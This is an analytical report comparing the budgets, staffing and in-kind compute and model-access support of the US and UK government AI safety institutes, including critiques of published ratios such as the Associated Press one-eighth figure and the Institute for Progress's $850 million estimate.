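The most recent usable staff total for the US centre comes from Japan's institute, which put it at about 60 in March 2026. In the same passage, it gives a similar figure for the EU's AI Office. Japan's institute says its own count covers full- and part-time staff, but doesn't say whether the other three counts do.

The American figure is hard to reconcile with NIST's budget. For fiscal 2026, NIST planned 82 FTEs and $56 million for all its AI work, with the money covering staff and all other costs. About $11 million of that was for the centre. If all 60 of the centre's people were full-time and paid from this budget, it would have 73% of the staff and 20% of the money. The rest of NIST's AI work would have 22 FTEs and $45 million, or about $2 million per FTE.

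Large research contracts could account for some of that imbalance, but a simpler explanation is that the headcount of 60 includes people who work part-time or whose pay comes from elsewhere.

NIST's submission also shows the difference between posts and working time. The 82 FTEs correspond to 93 positions, some of which NIST evidently expected to be empty or part-time for some of the year. For fiscal 2027 it requested 34 more positions for AI but only 25 more FTEs, which is consistent with the new staff starting about three months into the year. Comparing the 34 positions with another country's FTEs would overstate NIST's growth that year by more than a third.

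The centre has probably shrunk since March. The Associated Press story on ABC News reported departures in November, and none of the six teams listed on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was hiring when NIST updated the page on 30 September. One team, Applied Systems, also takes researchers through a fellowship programme of the National Academies, an American scientific body. The 60 may or may not include these fellows.

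### Staff lent to an American agency

The Institute for Progress recommends two kinds of loan as temporary ways to enlarge the centre without a bigger appropriation.

A detail is a temporary assignment of a federal employee to other work, after which the person returns to their usual job. If the detail is non-reimbursable, the employee's home agency keeps paying their salary and the host agency does not pay it back. For instance, a cybersecurity specialist from the Department of Energy could spend six months testing models at the centre while their salary appeared in the Department of Energy's accounts.

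Details, or temporary staff assignments, can last only a few months. In March 2026, NIST's semiconductor office advertised two full-time, 120-day administrative details (*CPO Detail Announcement*, 2026). Each person adds one to the headcount while they are there, but only about a third of an FTE over the year.

The other kind of loan brings in people from outside the federal government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act covers people from universities, nonprofit organisations, and state and local government, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. The two employers negotiate who pays, so an assignment may cost the agency a full salary, part of one or nothing. Americans call these assignments "IPAs", a name unrelated to Japan's IPA.

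Such loans are an established way of filling gaps in expertise. In a law article, Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) describe "governing by assignment" as an important response by agencies to their shortage of specialists, and say legal scholars had overlooked it. There seems to be no public count of people working at the centre on either kind of loan.

### The officials moving towards the White House

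Lending can also take staff away from the centre. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official had told The Information that the commerce secretary invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

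The report did not say who would pay the three. If they go on non-reimbursable details, NIST will keep paying them and they may stay in the centre's staff figures, even if they spend all their time on White House work. If the White House hires them, they will leave both NIST's payroll and the centre's staff figures. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in which officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which would not require any change in pay or employer.

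Three people are about 5% of a staff of 60. They would be a larger share of the White House science office, which had an estimated 33 FTEs in fiscal 2026, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Adding them to that office's total without removing them from the centre's would count them twice.

The centre's leadership is similarly hard to count. It has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. A headcount would include him as one person at each organisation, though he divides one working week between them.

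### What $10 million pays for

Dividing a budget by the full cost per post gives the number of posts it could fund, which can be checked against the staff number. The Institute for Progress starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of a post, which gives about $350,000. It took the multiplier from NIST's fiscal 2025 budget, in which the agency's internal running costs, including pay, were 1.78 times its salaries.

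At $350,000 a post, $10 million pays for at most about 29 people and leaves nothing for computing. The Institute adds 10% for further overheads, then 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. This brings the cost to about $454,000 per post, so $10 million pays for 22 posts.

The salary figure is the weakest part of the calculation. The Institute calls $195,200 a midpoint for technical staff because some senior researchers would earn more, but it applies the same figure to administrators. In December 2025, NIST advertised a technical post at the centre with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200, so the Institute's midpoint was the top of that range.

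The table shows how many posts the centre could afford under different assumptions. The $15 million column includes half of the centre's technology loan.

| Cost per post | What it assumes | Posts for $10 million | Posts for $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $217,000 | Lowest advertised salary, times 1.8 | 46 | 69 |
| $350,000 | Highest advertised salary, times 1.8 | 29 | 43 |
| $454,000 | Highest salary, plus further overheads, contracts and computing | 22 | 33 |

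### When the headcount is above the ceiling

At the Institute's cost per post, $10 million would pay for about 30 people, half the staff of 60. Split equally among 60 people, it would come to $167,000 each, or a salary of about $93,000 after overheads, which is well below the lowest salary in the vacancy notice. The centre is therefore very unlikely to employ 60 full-time people on $10 million.

A $15 million budget could cover an average salary of about $139,000, within the advertised range, but that would leave no money for the computing and contracts the centre needs to test advanced models.

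Several things could explain the excess even if the centre has not overspent and both figures are correct. Other agencies or other parts of NIST may be paying some of the staff. Some of the 60 may work part-time, or be collaborators whom a strict count would leave out. NIST may also be paying for offices and administration from money outside the $10 million, which would reduce the centre's cost per post. On the available evidence, staff paid by others and part-time work are the most likely explanations, but nothing published shows how much each contributes.

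Whatever the mix, a headcount this far above the ceiling is a reason not to measure the centre's capacity by its budget alone. If 31 of the 60 worked there full-time at someone else's expense, their work would be worth nearly $11 million a year at the Institute's rate, more than the centre's own $10 million budget. If the 60 were mostly part-timers, the budget would be a much better guide to how much work the centre can do. In both cases, dividing the budget by 60 would give the wrong cost per employee.

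The UK institute easily passes the same test. Even if it has 200 staff, its £66 million budget for 2025–26 comes to £330,000 per person, about four times DSIT's average staff cost of £84,000. The difference could pay for higher salaries, rented computing and grants. This doesn't prove that the institute has 200 staff, because a staff of 150 would pass too.

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 also passes. At $350,000 each, the 34 new positions would cost $11.9 million in a full year, leaving about $4 million of the $16.1 million increase for computing and contracts. More would remain in the first year, when NIST expected to pay for only 25 FTEs.

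## Valuing free computing and model access

An AI safety institute can run an expensive test without paying for it if another public body lends it a supercomputer, or if the company that built the model lets testers use it for free. The institute's budget often leaves out this help, so anyone comparing budgets has to estimate its value separately.

### Why thorough tests are expensive

In early July 2026, the UK institute (AISI) published *More compute, more capability*, a briefing on AI agents. These are models that work through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the mistakes. Every step uses tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token. Testers normally limit the number of tokens, and an agent that reaches the limit fails the task.

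The institute's researchers recorded how many tasks agents solved at different token limits. In the institute's own hacking exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public software engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25%. One exercise on a practice computer network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

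A lower token limit also made the models appear less capable. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours.

More computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code. But hacking is one of the main risks the institute studies, and its researchers concluded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The news service MLex included that line in its summary of the briefing, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI has an interest in showing that tests need more computing,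 but the same pattern on public tests makes its finding easier to trust.

The briefing has no prices, but Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each. If raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens made every run use 20 times as many tokens, the bill would be about $800,000 at the same price per token. That is an upper estimate, because agents finish many tasks before they reach the limit.

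$800,000 is a lot of money for a small institute. Under the Institute for Progress's formula for the US centre's costs, a $10 million budget would include about $680,000 for a year's computing. A centre of that size can run at most one such set of tests unless someone else pays.

### Public supercomputers

The UK institute's main source of free public computing is the AI Research Resource, a supercomputer network to which the government gave it priority access in 2023. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) later guaranteed the institute "dedicated compute access", which suggests a reserved share of the machines rather than just a place at the front of the queue. The roadmap's summary does not give the size of that share.

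The resource now consists of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page. Other users have to apply for time. In one round, described in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million processor-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Isambard-AI, to use over six or 12 months. Successful applicants get computing time but no money.

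A grant to the University of Bristol pays for Isambard-AI. According to the project description on Isambard's documentation site, the money comes from the Treasury through UKRI, the public research funder. The grant covers the hardware, site preparation, electricity, security and staff for five years of operation. Research on AI safety is one of its stated purposes, and the description lists the Taskforce among the bodies the machine should support. The grant already covers the running costs, so the university has little reason to charge the institute.

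The cost is therefore in the research funder's budget. Before DSIT's breakup, a department-wide total would have included both the supercomputer and the institute. Now one department supplies the computing and another runs the tests.

Valued at cost, Isambard-AI probably adds a modest amount to British spending on the institute, although the institute's share of the machine isn't known. The University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* reports the size of the grant. If the £225 million covers everything in the grant, the machine costs £45 million a year over five years. A 10% share would then cost £4.5 million a year, which is 7.5% of the institute's planned £60 million for 2026–27. Even the whole machine would cost less per year than the institute.

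DSIT plans to spend over £1 billion on expanding the resource twentyfold by 2030. If the institute kept a fixed percentage of the total, its free computing would also grow twentyfold, while its own budget stayed at £60 million.

### Access and credits from developers

AI developers may support institutes by letting testers use a model before its release or by giving them deeper access than customers get. They may also provide credits, which are prepaid allowances for using a model or a cloud service, and assign engineers to help with the tests. Valuing the engineers' work raises the same questions as valuing the work of staff lent by other employers.

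Early access is the hardest of these to value because unreleased models aren't sold and so have no market price. Yet testing a model before its release may be the most useful thing an institute does.

Both the British and the American bodies receive this kind of help. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported voluntary collaborations with the UK institute and the US centre to test and strengthen their models' safeguards (Tom Whittaker, Burges Salmon, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). The companies gave the testers deep access to their systems. DSIT reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the UK institute had secured access agreements with the major developers.

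These descriptions cover access and cooperation, but not who pays for the tokens. A developer might waive the charge, give the institute credits or bill it at the normal price. Depending on the arrangement, an institute's budget could include or exclude the cost of a large set of tests. Anyone writing to an institute about its spending should ask how many tokens it used in the year and how many it paid for.

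Free access can also change the gap in resources between two institutes. Suppose one has a budget of 80 and another has 10, and developers give each access worth 10. The larger institute has eight times the budget but only 4.5 times the total resources. Since OpenAI and Anthropic work with both the UK institute and the US centre, comparing budgets alone may overstate the difference in how much testing each can do.

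### Three ways to put a price on it

The basic way to value free computing is to multiply the number of processor-hours by a price per hour. For access to a developer's model, the number of tokens or test runs replaces the number of hours. An institute can look up the quantity, but there are three reasonable choices of price.

The market price is what an ordinary customer would pay. It is often public, and it is suitable for comparisons with an institute that buys the same service. But it can be too high, because large customers negotiate discounts.

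Published figures are enough to estimate what computing time on Isambard-AI costs its provider. The machine has about 5,300 chips, plus 168 from its first phase, which could supply about 239 million chip-hours over five years if they ran constantly. Dividing the £225 million spent on the machine by that total gives 94 pence per chip-hour. No supercomputer is in use all the time, and at 70% use the cost would be £1.34. Developers don't normally publish what it costs them to run a model, so outsiders can only guess at the equivalent figure for model access.

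The last method counts only what the institute would otherwise have bought. People use more of something when it is free, so this figure is usually the lowest. It is the best measure of how much money the support saves the institute, but even the institute's managers might struggle to say what they would have bought.

The table applies these methods to two gifts. One is 1.4 million processor-hours on Isambard-AI, the most that an ordinary project could request. The other is 100 runs of GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by searching the web and using other tools. Hugging Face puts the price of a single run on a leading model at $2,829.

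| Method | 1.4 million processor-hours | 100 runs of GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | £2.8 million | $283,000 |
| Cost to the provider | £1.3 million | $113,000 |
| What the institute would otherwise have bought | £0.7 million | $71,000 |

The market price of the supercomputer time is assumed to be £2 an hour, since rental prices vary with the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract. The provider's cost is the 94 pence above for Isambard-AI and an assumed 40% of the published price for GAIA. The last row assumes that an institute that had to pay would have bought a quarter as much, so it is exactly a quarter of the first. Different assumptions would change the gap, but someone who did not know which method a compiler had used could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

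Valuing access at market price would also make an institute with a wasteful set-up appear to receive far more support than an efficient one that ran the same tests. Hugging Face reports a 33-fold spread in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks. The $2,829 figure also leaves out caching, which reuses earlier processing and can lower the bill.

The cost of providing time on a public supercomputer could understate its value if other people want that time. In June 2026 Sovereign AI, the government's fund for British AI companies, reported that over 200 applicants had asked for more than 67 million processor-hours in three months (*We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million in a year at full use. Companies and universities can't use the hours reserved for the institute, so each hour is probably worth more than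 the 94 pence it costs to provide.

### Credits larger than the cash

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab shows how much company credits can add to a headline figure. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) opens with "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". Only £100 million of that is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to provide the rest, up to £200 million, but not in cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

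OpenAI's share is £100 million of computing and model credits, in addition to access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic's share of up to £100 million covers credits, access and technical support. Although the two shares cover different things, HM Treasury described the whole £200 million as model credits in a press release on the same day.

The companies set the prices at which the lab will spend its credits. If those are list prices, and serving the models costs the companies 40% of list price, as in the GAIA example, the £200 million in credits would cost them £80 million. If the lab would otherwise have spent only £50 million of its own money on these models, the credits save it £50 million. The lab's total backing could then be £300 million with the credits at face value, £180 million at the companies' cost, or £150 million at the lab's saving. Each total includes £100 million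 of public money, and Stan notes that the government did not say what period this covers.

Credits are also less flexible than money. The lab can't pay salaries with them or use OpenAI's credits to buy access to a rival's model. Unused credits are worth nothing to the lab, and "up to" means Anthropic may provide less. But if prices fall, the same credits will pay for more work.

Google DeepMind also plans to work with the lab on research and may give it access to DeepMind's models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its AI models for biology. The £300 million total includes neither contribution because nobody has given them a monetary value, so it depends partly on which companies chose to name an amount.

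None of this money belongs to the UK institute. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, and HM Treasury listed its £100 million separately from the additional £120 million for the institute. The two sums are easy to confuse because they were in the same package and the Cabinet Office compared the lab to the institute when describing how the lab would recruit staff and operate. Adding the lab's £300 million to the institute's £120 million would give £420 million, more than three times the new money promised to the institute.

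### Joint funds and shared gifts

The Alignment Project belongs to the institute, but much of its funding may come from elsewhere. The project funds outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI models behave as intended. The institute and its partners have raised £27 million for it. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* calls it "AISI's Alignment Project", so a reader could mistake the whole £27 million for the institute's own spending.

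The partners include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, along with several charitable funders, a Canadian research institute and the Australian government's AI safety institute. If a table lists the £27 million as British spending and also includes Australia's contribution in Australian spending, it counts that contribution twice. Amazon Web Services sells cloud computing, so its share may be computing credits rather than cash.

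Adding the £27 million to the £66 million for 2025–26 would treat the partners' money as British public spending. It may also count the institute's own contribution twice, since that may already be part of its regular budget. The fund also pays for research elsewhere, so its size is a poor guide to how many tests the institute's own staff can run. To include the fund properly, a compiler would need to know each partner's contribution, in cash and in kind, and the years it covers.

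News reports can also credit one institute with a gift to a whole country. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety of AI agents in Britain. The German-language summary of trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reports that Nvidia is supporting the AI Security Institute. But The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) names the recipients as projects led by Oxford and University College London, along with Imperial College London. British cloud companies will deliver the computing, at $50 million a year.

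The institute may well get some of the $50 million gift, but nothing in the two reports justifies crediting it with the whole amount. Doing so would add about £37 million, at the exchange rate in Moon's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), and raise the institute's yearly figure from £60 million to £97 million.

### Whether to count free support

The argument for counting free computing and model access is that they support the same work that budgets fund. In an experiment, the UK institute found that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing the testers allow. An institute with a small budget and plenty of free tokens might therefore discover a danger that a better-funded one missed. Leaving out free support makes the first institute look weaker than it is, and could lead legislators to give it money for computing it already has.

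The case against counting free credits in an institute's budget is that the total would no longer measure what the government spends. No legislature voted for the credits, and the developer decides what they are worth. If the developer halved its prices, the value of the same tests would also halve, even though the institute would be doing the same amount of work. A government could also appear to increase its spending on AI safety by announcing a company's gift.

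Adding the support to the budget would also hide how far an institute depends on the companies it tests. The agreements of October 2025 were voluntary, so a developer unhappy with an institute's findings might be able to withdraw its help. An institute that receives half its resources as company credits is more exposed to that risk than one funded entirely with public money, but the two would look the same if their totals were equal. The UK institute already faces this risk because OpenAI and Anthropic support its Alignment Project while it tests their models. That doesn't show that its results are biased, but readers need to know about the connection.

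Both sides are partly right, and listing free computing and model access separately from money satisfies both. The budget column should contain only money, with the free support beside it in physical units, such as processor-hours or tokens, along with the provider and the period covered. Anyone who adds a value in pounds or dollars should state the valuation method. The table should also separate support an institute has used from support it has only been promised, just as it would separate actual spending from announced funding.

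For the UK institute, the entries would currently look like this:

| Item | Published amount | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned budget for 2026–27 | £60 million | The government, through the host department |
| Time on public supercomputers | Dedicated access, with no size in the roadmap's summary | The government, through UKRI |
| Access to developers' models | No value given | The developers |
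| Alignment Project | £27 million in all, for outside research | The institute and its partners |

The table excludes the Biosecurity Lab, because it is a different organisation, and Nvidia's gift, because the institute's share is unknown. The institute could easily fill in the supercomputer row, because Isambard and other shared machines normally record how many hours each user takes. Readers could then apply their own price to those hours.

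## Converting to a common unit and testing the ranking

The Associated Press put the US centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million in late October 2026, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the £60 million planned for the UK institute in 2026–27 is worth about $80 million, which matches the Associated Press's ratio.

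The ABC News story gives no source for the ratio, but the British figure behind it is probably £60 million. The £66 million for 2025–26 would be worth $88 million, closer to nine times the American sum.

Anyone repeating the calculation has to choose which years to pair, which exchange rate to use and whether to adjust for the size of the two countries. Some of these choices hardly change the result, while others make it several times larger.

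### Matching the years

The American 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, covered the second half of Britain's 2025–26 fiscal year and the first half of its 2026–27 fiscal year. Half of each British budget is £33 million and £30 million, which gives £63 million for the same 12 months. That is $84 million, or 8.4 times the American figure.

This method assumes that an institute spends evenly through the year. It estimates how much each institute had over the same period, and it makes little difference when budgets are steady.

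The mismatch between fiscal years matters more when a budget is about to jump. If the £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October covers three years from April 2027, the UK institute will have £60 million in 2026–27 and £100 million in 2027–28. American fiscal 2027 covers half of each British year, so the matching figure is £80 million. Using either British year alone would make the figure £20 million too low or too high.

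### Exchange rates and local prices

Dividing a converted figure by the original amount gives the exchange rate used, but only roughly if the figures are rounded. The Reuters story on the October package converted £600 million to $800 million, which implies a rate of about $1.33 to the pound. For a whole year's spending, a central bank's published average rate for that year is better than the rate on the day an article appeared.

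Exchange rates also change. OMFIF's 2024 conversion used $1.27 to the pound, which would make £60 million worth $76 million. Converting each year's budget at that year's rate would show the institute gaining $4 million even if its budget in pounds stayed the same. A series over several years should therefore use one rate throughout. The choice of rate has little effect on the ratio between the UK and US budgets, because the pound would have to fall to about $1.17 for the ratio to drop from eight to seven.

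Converting a budget at the market exchange rate gives its value in another currency but doesn't account for what the money buys at home, where salaries and rents may be lower. Purchasing power parity, or PPP, is a conversion rate based on what the same basket of goods and services costs in each country. Recent international estimates put the pound at roughly $1.40 to $1.50 on this measure. At those rates, the UK institute's £60 million becomes $84 million to $90 million, and the ratio rises to between 8.4 and 9.

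The basket of goods and services used to calculate purchasing power parity covers a whole economy, but an AI safety institute mainly buys researchers' time and computing. Cloud companies sell computing on an international market, so the market exchange rate suits that part of the budget. Researchers' pay varies much more between countries than the price of computing does.

Suppose the UK institute spends half its £60 million on 200 posts at £150,000 each, a figure chosen only for illustration. At the $350,000 that the Institute for Progress allows for an American post, the same staff would cost $70 million. Converting the other £30 million at the market exchange rate brings the total to $110 million, or 11 times the US centre's budget. But the $350,000 figure is based on the highest salary in NIST's vacancy notice. Using the lowest salary reduces the total to $84 million, almost the same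 as under ordinary PPP.

Adjusting for local prices therefore probably widens the gap between the two institutes. How much it widens depends on pay scales that the UK institute has not published in this form. The market exchange rate is the better choice for a headline, provided the writer gives the rate and its date.

### Inflation

When a comparison covers several years, government statisticians usually adjust for inflation with the GDP deflator, a measure of price changes across the whole economy. HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2026* (2026) gives British spending both in cash and in 2025–26 prices, and the ratio between the two can be used to adjust the institute's budget for inflation. The table leaves out the extra £120 million.

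| Financial year | Cash | In 2025–26 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £50 million (assumed average) | £53.8 million |
| 2024–25 | £50 million (assumed average) | £51.7 million |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | £66.0 million |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | £58.8 million |
| 2027–28 | £60 million | £57.7 million |
| 2028–29 | £60 million | £56.6 million |

The budget grew by 32% in cash terms between 2023–24 and 2025–26, or 23% after inflation. Without the new money, the 2028–29 budget would buy 14% less than the 2025–26 budget.

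The deflator only roughly captures changes in an AI safety institute's costs. The price of running a given AI model tends to fall quickly, while competition from AI companies may push researchers' pay up faster than other wages. To compare budgets across countries, analysts should first adjust each one with its own country's deflator and then convert it at a single exchange rate.

### Allowing for the size of the country

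The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom and an economy nearly eight times as large. Dividing each budget by population, national income or government spending adjusts for this difference in size, and makes the American figure look much smaller relative to the British one.

The calculations below use round numbers: 345 million people, a $31 trillion economy and $7 trillion of federal spending for the United States, and 70 million people and a $4 trillion economy for the United Kingdom. For British public spending, they use the £1,419 billion planned for 2026–27, according to HM Treasury.

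| Measure | UK institute | US centre | UK as a multiple | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars at the market rate | $80 million | $10 million | 8 | Which institute has more money? |
| Dollars at PPP | $84–90 million | $10 million | 8.4–9 | Which can buy more at local prices? |
| Per resident | $1.15 | 3 cents | 40 | How much does each person contribute? |
| Per $1 million of national income | $20 | 32 cents | 62 | How large is the effort for the country's wealth? |
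| Per million of government spending | £42 | $1.43 | 30 | How high a priority is it for the government? |

Only the first two rows are relevant to how much testing an institute can do. Testing a new model for hacking ability costs about the same whether the country has 6 million people or 345 million, so the US centre does not need five times the British budget to run the same tests. The other rows measure effort, which is fair to ask about when a government has promised to take AI safety seriously.

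Different measures can also rank different institutes first. Singapore's grant, averaged over an assumed five years, is about US$7.4 million a year, less than a tenth of the British budget. But that is about $1.20 for each of Singapore's roughly 6 million people, slightly more than the United Kingdom's figure per person.

The Associated Press hinted at another basis for comparison when it described the United Kingdom as "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies". Dividing budgets by private investment in AI, as the Center for AI Policy did in 2024, would widen the gap further and make a country's public spending look worse whenever its companies raised more money.

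### Recomputing the one-eighth ratio

The next table starts from the Associated Press ratio and changes one input at a time, with every conversion at $1.34.

| Change | UK institute | US centre | UK as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | $10 million | 8.0 |
| British money for the same 12 months as fiscal 2026 | $84 million | $10 million | 8.4 |
| American figure includes half of the technology loan | $80 million | $15 million | 5.4 |
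| American figure is the request for 2027 | $80 million | $27 million | 3.0 |
| American figure is all of NIST's AI money | $80 million | $55 million | 1.5 |
| British figure includes £40 million a year of new money | $134 million | $10 million | 13.4 |

The first two rows are the closest to a fair comparison of budgets, because both compare a sum planned for one institute with a sum planned for the other. The budget stages still differ slightly, because $10 million is the most NIST may give the centre. If NIST allocated only $8 million, the starting ratio would be 10.

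The 5.4 suits a comparison of how much work the two could do in 2026, but not of what their legislatures provided.

The ratio of 3 compares a British plan with an American request. Both show what a government intends to spend, but Parliament very rarely rejects a British government's spending plans, while Congress often rewrites a president's. The British plan is therefore much more likely to be funded.

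The 1.5 figure compares a single British institute with a whole programme that includes NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. A comparable British total would have to include AI work at other public bodies. DSIT's research plans include £131 million in 2026–27 for the National Measurement System, which funds the kind of measurement science NIST does, but they give no figure for the AI portion.

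The last row has the opposite fault. It compares British money that may not arrive until April 2027 with an American budget for the year that ended in September 2026. If both governments' expansions go ahead, the figures for American fiscal 2027 would be about $107 million for Britain and $27 million for the United States, a ratio of 4. If Congress keeps the American centre at $10 million, the ratio would be almost 11.

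So the Associated Press ratio stands, but it lacks some labels. Stated more fully, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the centre in fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of the £60 million ($80 million) that the British government plans for its institute in 2026–27.

### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

The Institute for Progress makes a much bigger claim, that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it matched the fraction of "total government budget" that the United Kingdom spends on its own.

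The calculation divides the UK institute's budget by British government spending, then multiplies the result by American government spending. It needs no exchange rate because the first step gives a fraction.

The answer is well below $850 million when calculated from official British totals and $7 trillion of American federal spending. British public spending in 2025–26 was £1,360 billion, according to HM Treasury. The institute's £66 million was 0.0049% of that, and the same share of $7 trillion is $340 million. Using the £60 million and the planned public spending total for 2026–27 gives $296 million.

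A different figure for American spending can't explain the gap. Federal spending would have to be about $17.5 trillion for the British share in 2025–26 to come to $850 million.

A narrower total for British public spending could explain it. HM Treasury divides public spending into departmental budgets, which it fixes in advance, and spending that is harder to control, such as £332 billion of social security benefits and £97 billion of central government debt interest. Dividing by departmental budgets alone gives a larger fraction, and dividing by only the day-to-day part of those budgets gives a still larger one.

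| British total used as the divisor | £66 million in 2025–26 | £60 million in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| All public spending | $340 million | $296 million |
| All departmental budgets | $722 million | $632 million |
| Day-to-day departmental budgets | $930 million | $806 million |

The $850 million lies between the two results in the last row. Dividing the £60 million for 2026–27 by the £497 billion of day-to-day departmental spending in 2025–26 gives $846 million, almost exactly the published figure, although this calculation mixes two years.

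That match is weak evidence of what the Institute did, because trying enough combinations will usually produce one that fits. An unrelated mistake, adding the £100 million of 2023 to the £66 million for 2025–26 and dividing by all public spending, gives $854 million, which fits equally well. The Institute's text doesn't show the working, but it links to a public spreadsheet for its cost estimates, where readers can look for the divisor.

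If the Institute did use day-to-day departmental spending, the claim has two faults. The British government counts research as capital, so the AI safety institute's money is not part of the day-to-day total. And the American figure of $7 trillion includes pensions, health insurance for the elderly and debt interest, while much of the equivalent British spending falls outside departmental budgets.

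The nearest American equivalent to British departmental budgets is discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which totals about $1.85 trillion. Applying the British institute's 2025–26 share of departmental spending to that total gives only $190 million. This is probably too low, because British departmental budgets include the National Health Service, while most American government health spending is outside the discretionary total.

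HM Treasury's total covers local councils and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the $7 trillion leaves out American states and cities. Including them would bring American government spending to roughly $11 trillion and the result to between $465 million and $535 million, a correction in the Institute's favour.

The best answer to the question as the Institute worded it is therefore around $300 million to $350 million counting federal spending, or about $500 million counting all levels of government. The published figure of $850 million is about twice what it should be. Its main point still holds, because even $300 million is 30 times the centre's ceiling.

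It is less clear what the $850 million figure adds to the case for a bigger centre. The centre would get that much if its budget matched a share of government spending. But the Institute, which argues for expanding the centre, estimates that it needs $84 million to do all the relevant tasks, about a tenth as much.

### When a rough figure is enough

A journalist could reasonably answer that these corrections change little. The United Kingdom spends much more on its institute than the United States does, whether the true ratio is five to one or nine to one.

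The reply holds for these two institutes, even when several doubtful choices all favour the United States. The US total is about $26 million if it includes the $15 million figure that counts the loan and another $11 million for 31 staff whom other employers might be paying. The UK total is about $60 million if it leaves out all the free computing and £15 million for research done elsewhere, since the AI Security Institute's website mentions more than £15 million in grants. The UK institute still has more than twice as much.

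The lead nearly disappears only if the American total also includes the rest of NIST's AI programme. The figures are then about $60 million and $55 million, but the comparison is no longer between two institutes.

Decisions that depend on the size of the gap need more than a rough figure. Raising the US centre's budget to the British level in dollars would take another $70 million a year, while raising it to the British share of government spending would take nearly $290 million. Both could be called "matching the UK", so a legislator who heard only that phrase would not know how much money was needed.

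Rough figures also cannot rank institutes with similar budgets. Several institutes that published figures in 2024 had about $10 million a year. The table uses 2024 exchange rates, including $1.08 to the euro.

| Institute | Middle estimate | Other plausible values | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | $10.0 million | $8.4–12.6 million | Six or four years instead of five |
| US centre | $10.0 million | Up to $15 million | Half of the technology loan, in fiscal 2026 |
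| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $7.4 million | $6.2–9.3 million | Six or four years instead of five |
| Canada's institute | $7.2 million | Up to $8.3 million | A slow first year leaves more for later ones |

Any ranking from first to fourth in this table would be mostly guesswork. The five-year period for the European money is only the Center for AI Policy's assumption. A four-year period would put the AI Office clearly ahead of a $10 million American centre, and a six-year period would put it behind.

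Even assuming a five-year period, the ranking depends on the exchange rate. The AI Office's €9.3 million a year is worth more than the other body's $10 million when the euro is above about $1.075, and less when it is below. The euro crossed that level several times during 2024, so the ranking could have reversed without either budget changing.

What a budget includes matters just as much at this scale. If a quarter of the AI Office's money went to enforcing the law, its testing budget would fall to $7.5 million, about the same as Singapore's and Canada's. Cutting the UK institute's budget by a quarter would still leave it far ahead of all four.

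### A model table row

A table can show these problems if each row includes more than a name and an amount. The row below is for the UK institute, with its columns listed vertically for readability.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Institute | AI Security Institute, United Kingdom |
| Amount | £60 million ($80 million at $1.34 to the pound, October 2026) |
| Stage | Allocation |
| Period | One year, April 2026 to March 2027 |
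| Boundary | The institute's own research line, with grants to outside researchers; probably includes researchers' pay and excludes most shared offices and services |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff by headcount; no published full-time equivalent |
| In-kind support | Dedicated supercomputer time and access to models before release; no published quantities |
| Source | DSIT's research and development plans to 2029/2030 |
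| Date | Published 30 October 2025, before the change of host and the extra £120 million |
| Range | £54 million to £90 million ($72 million to $121 million) |

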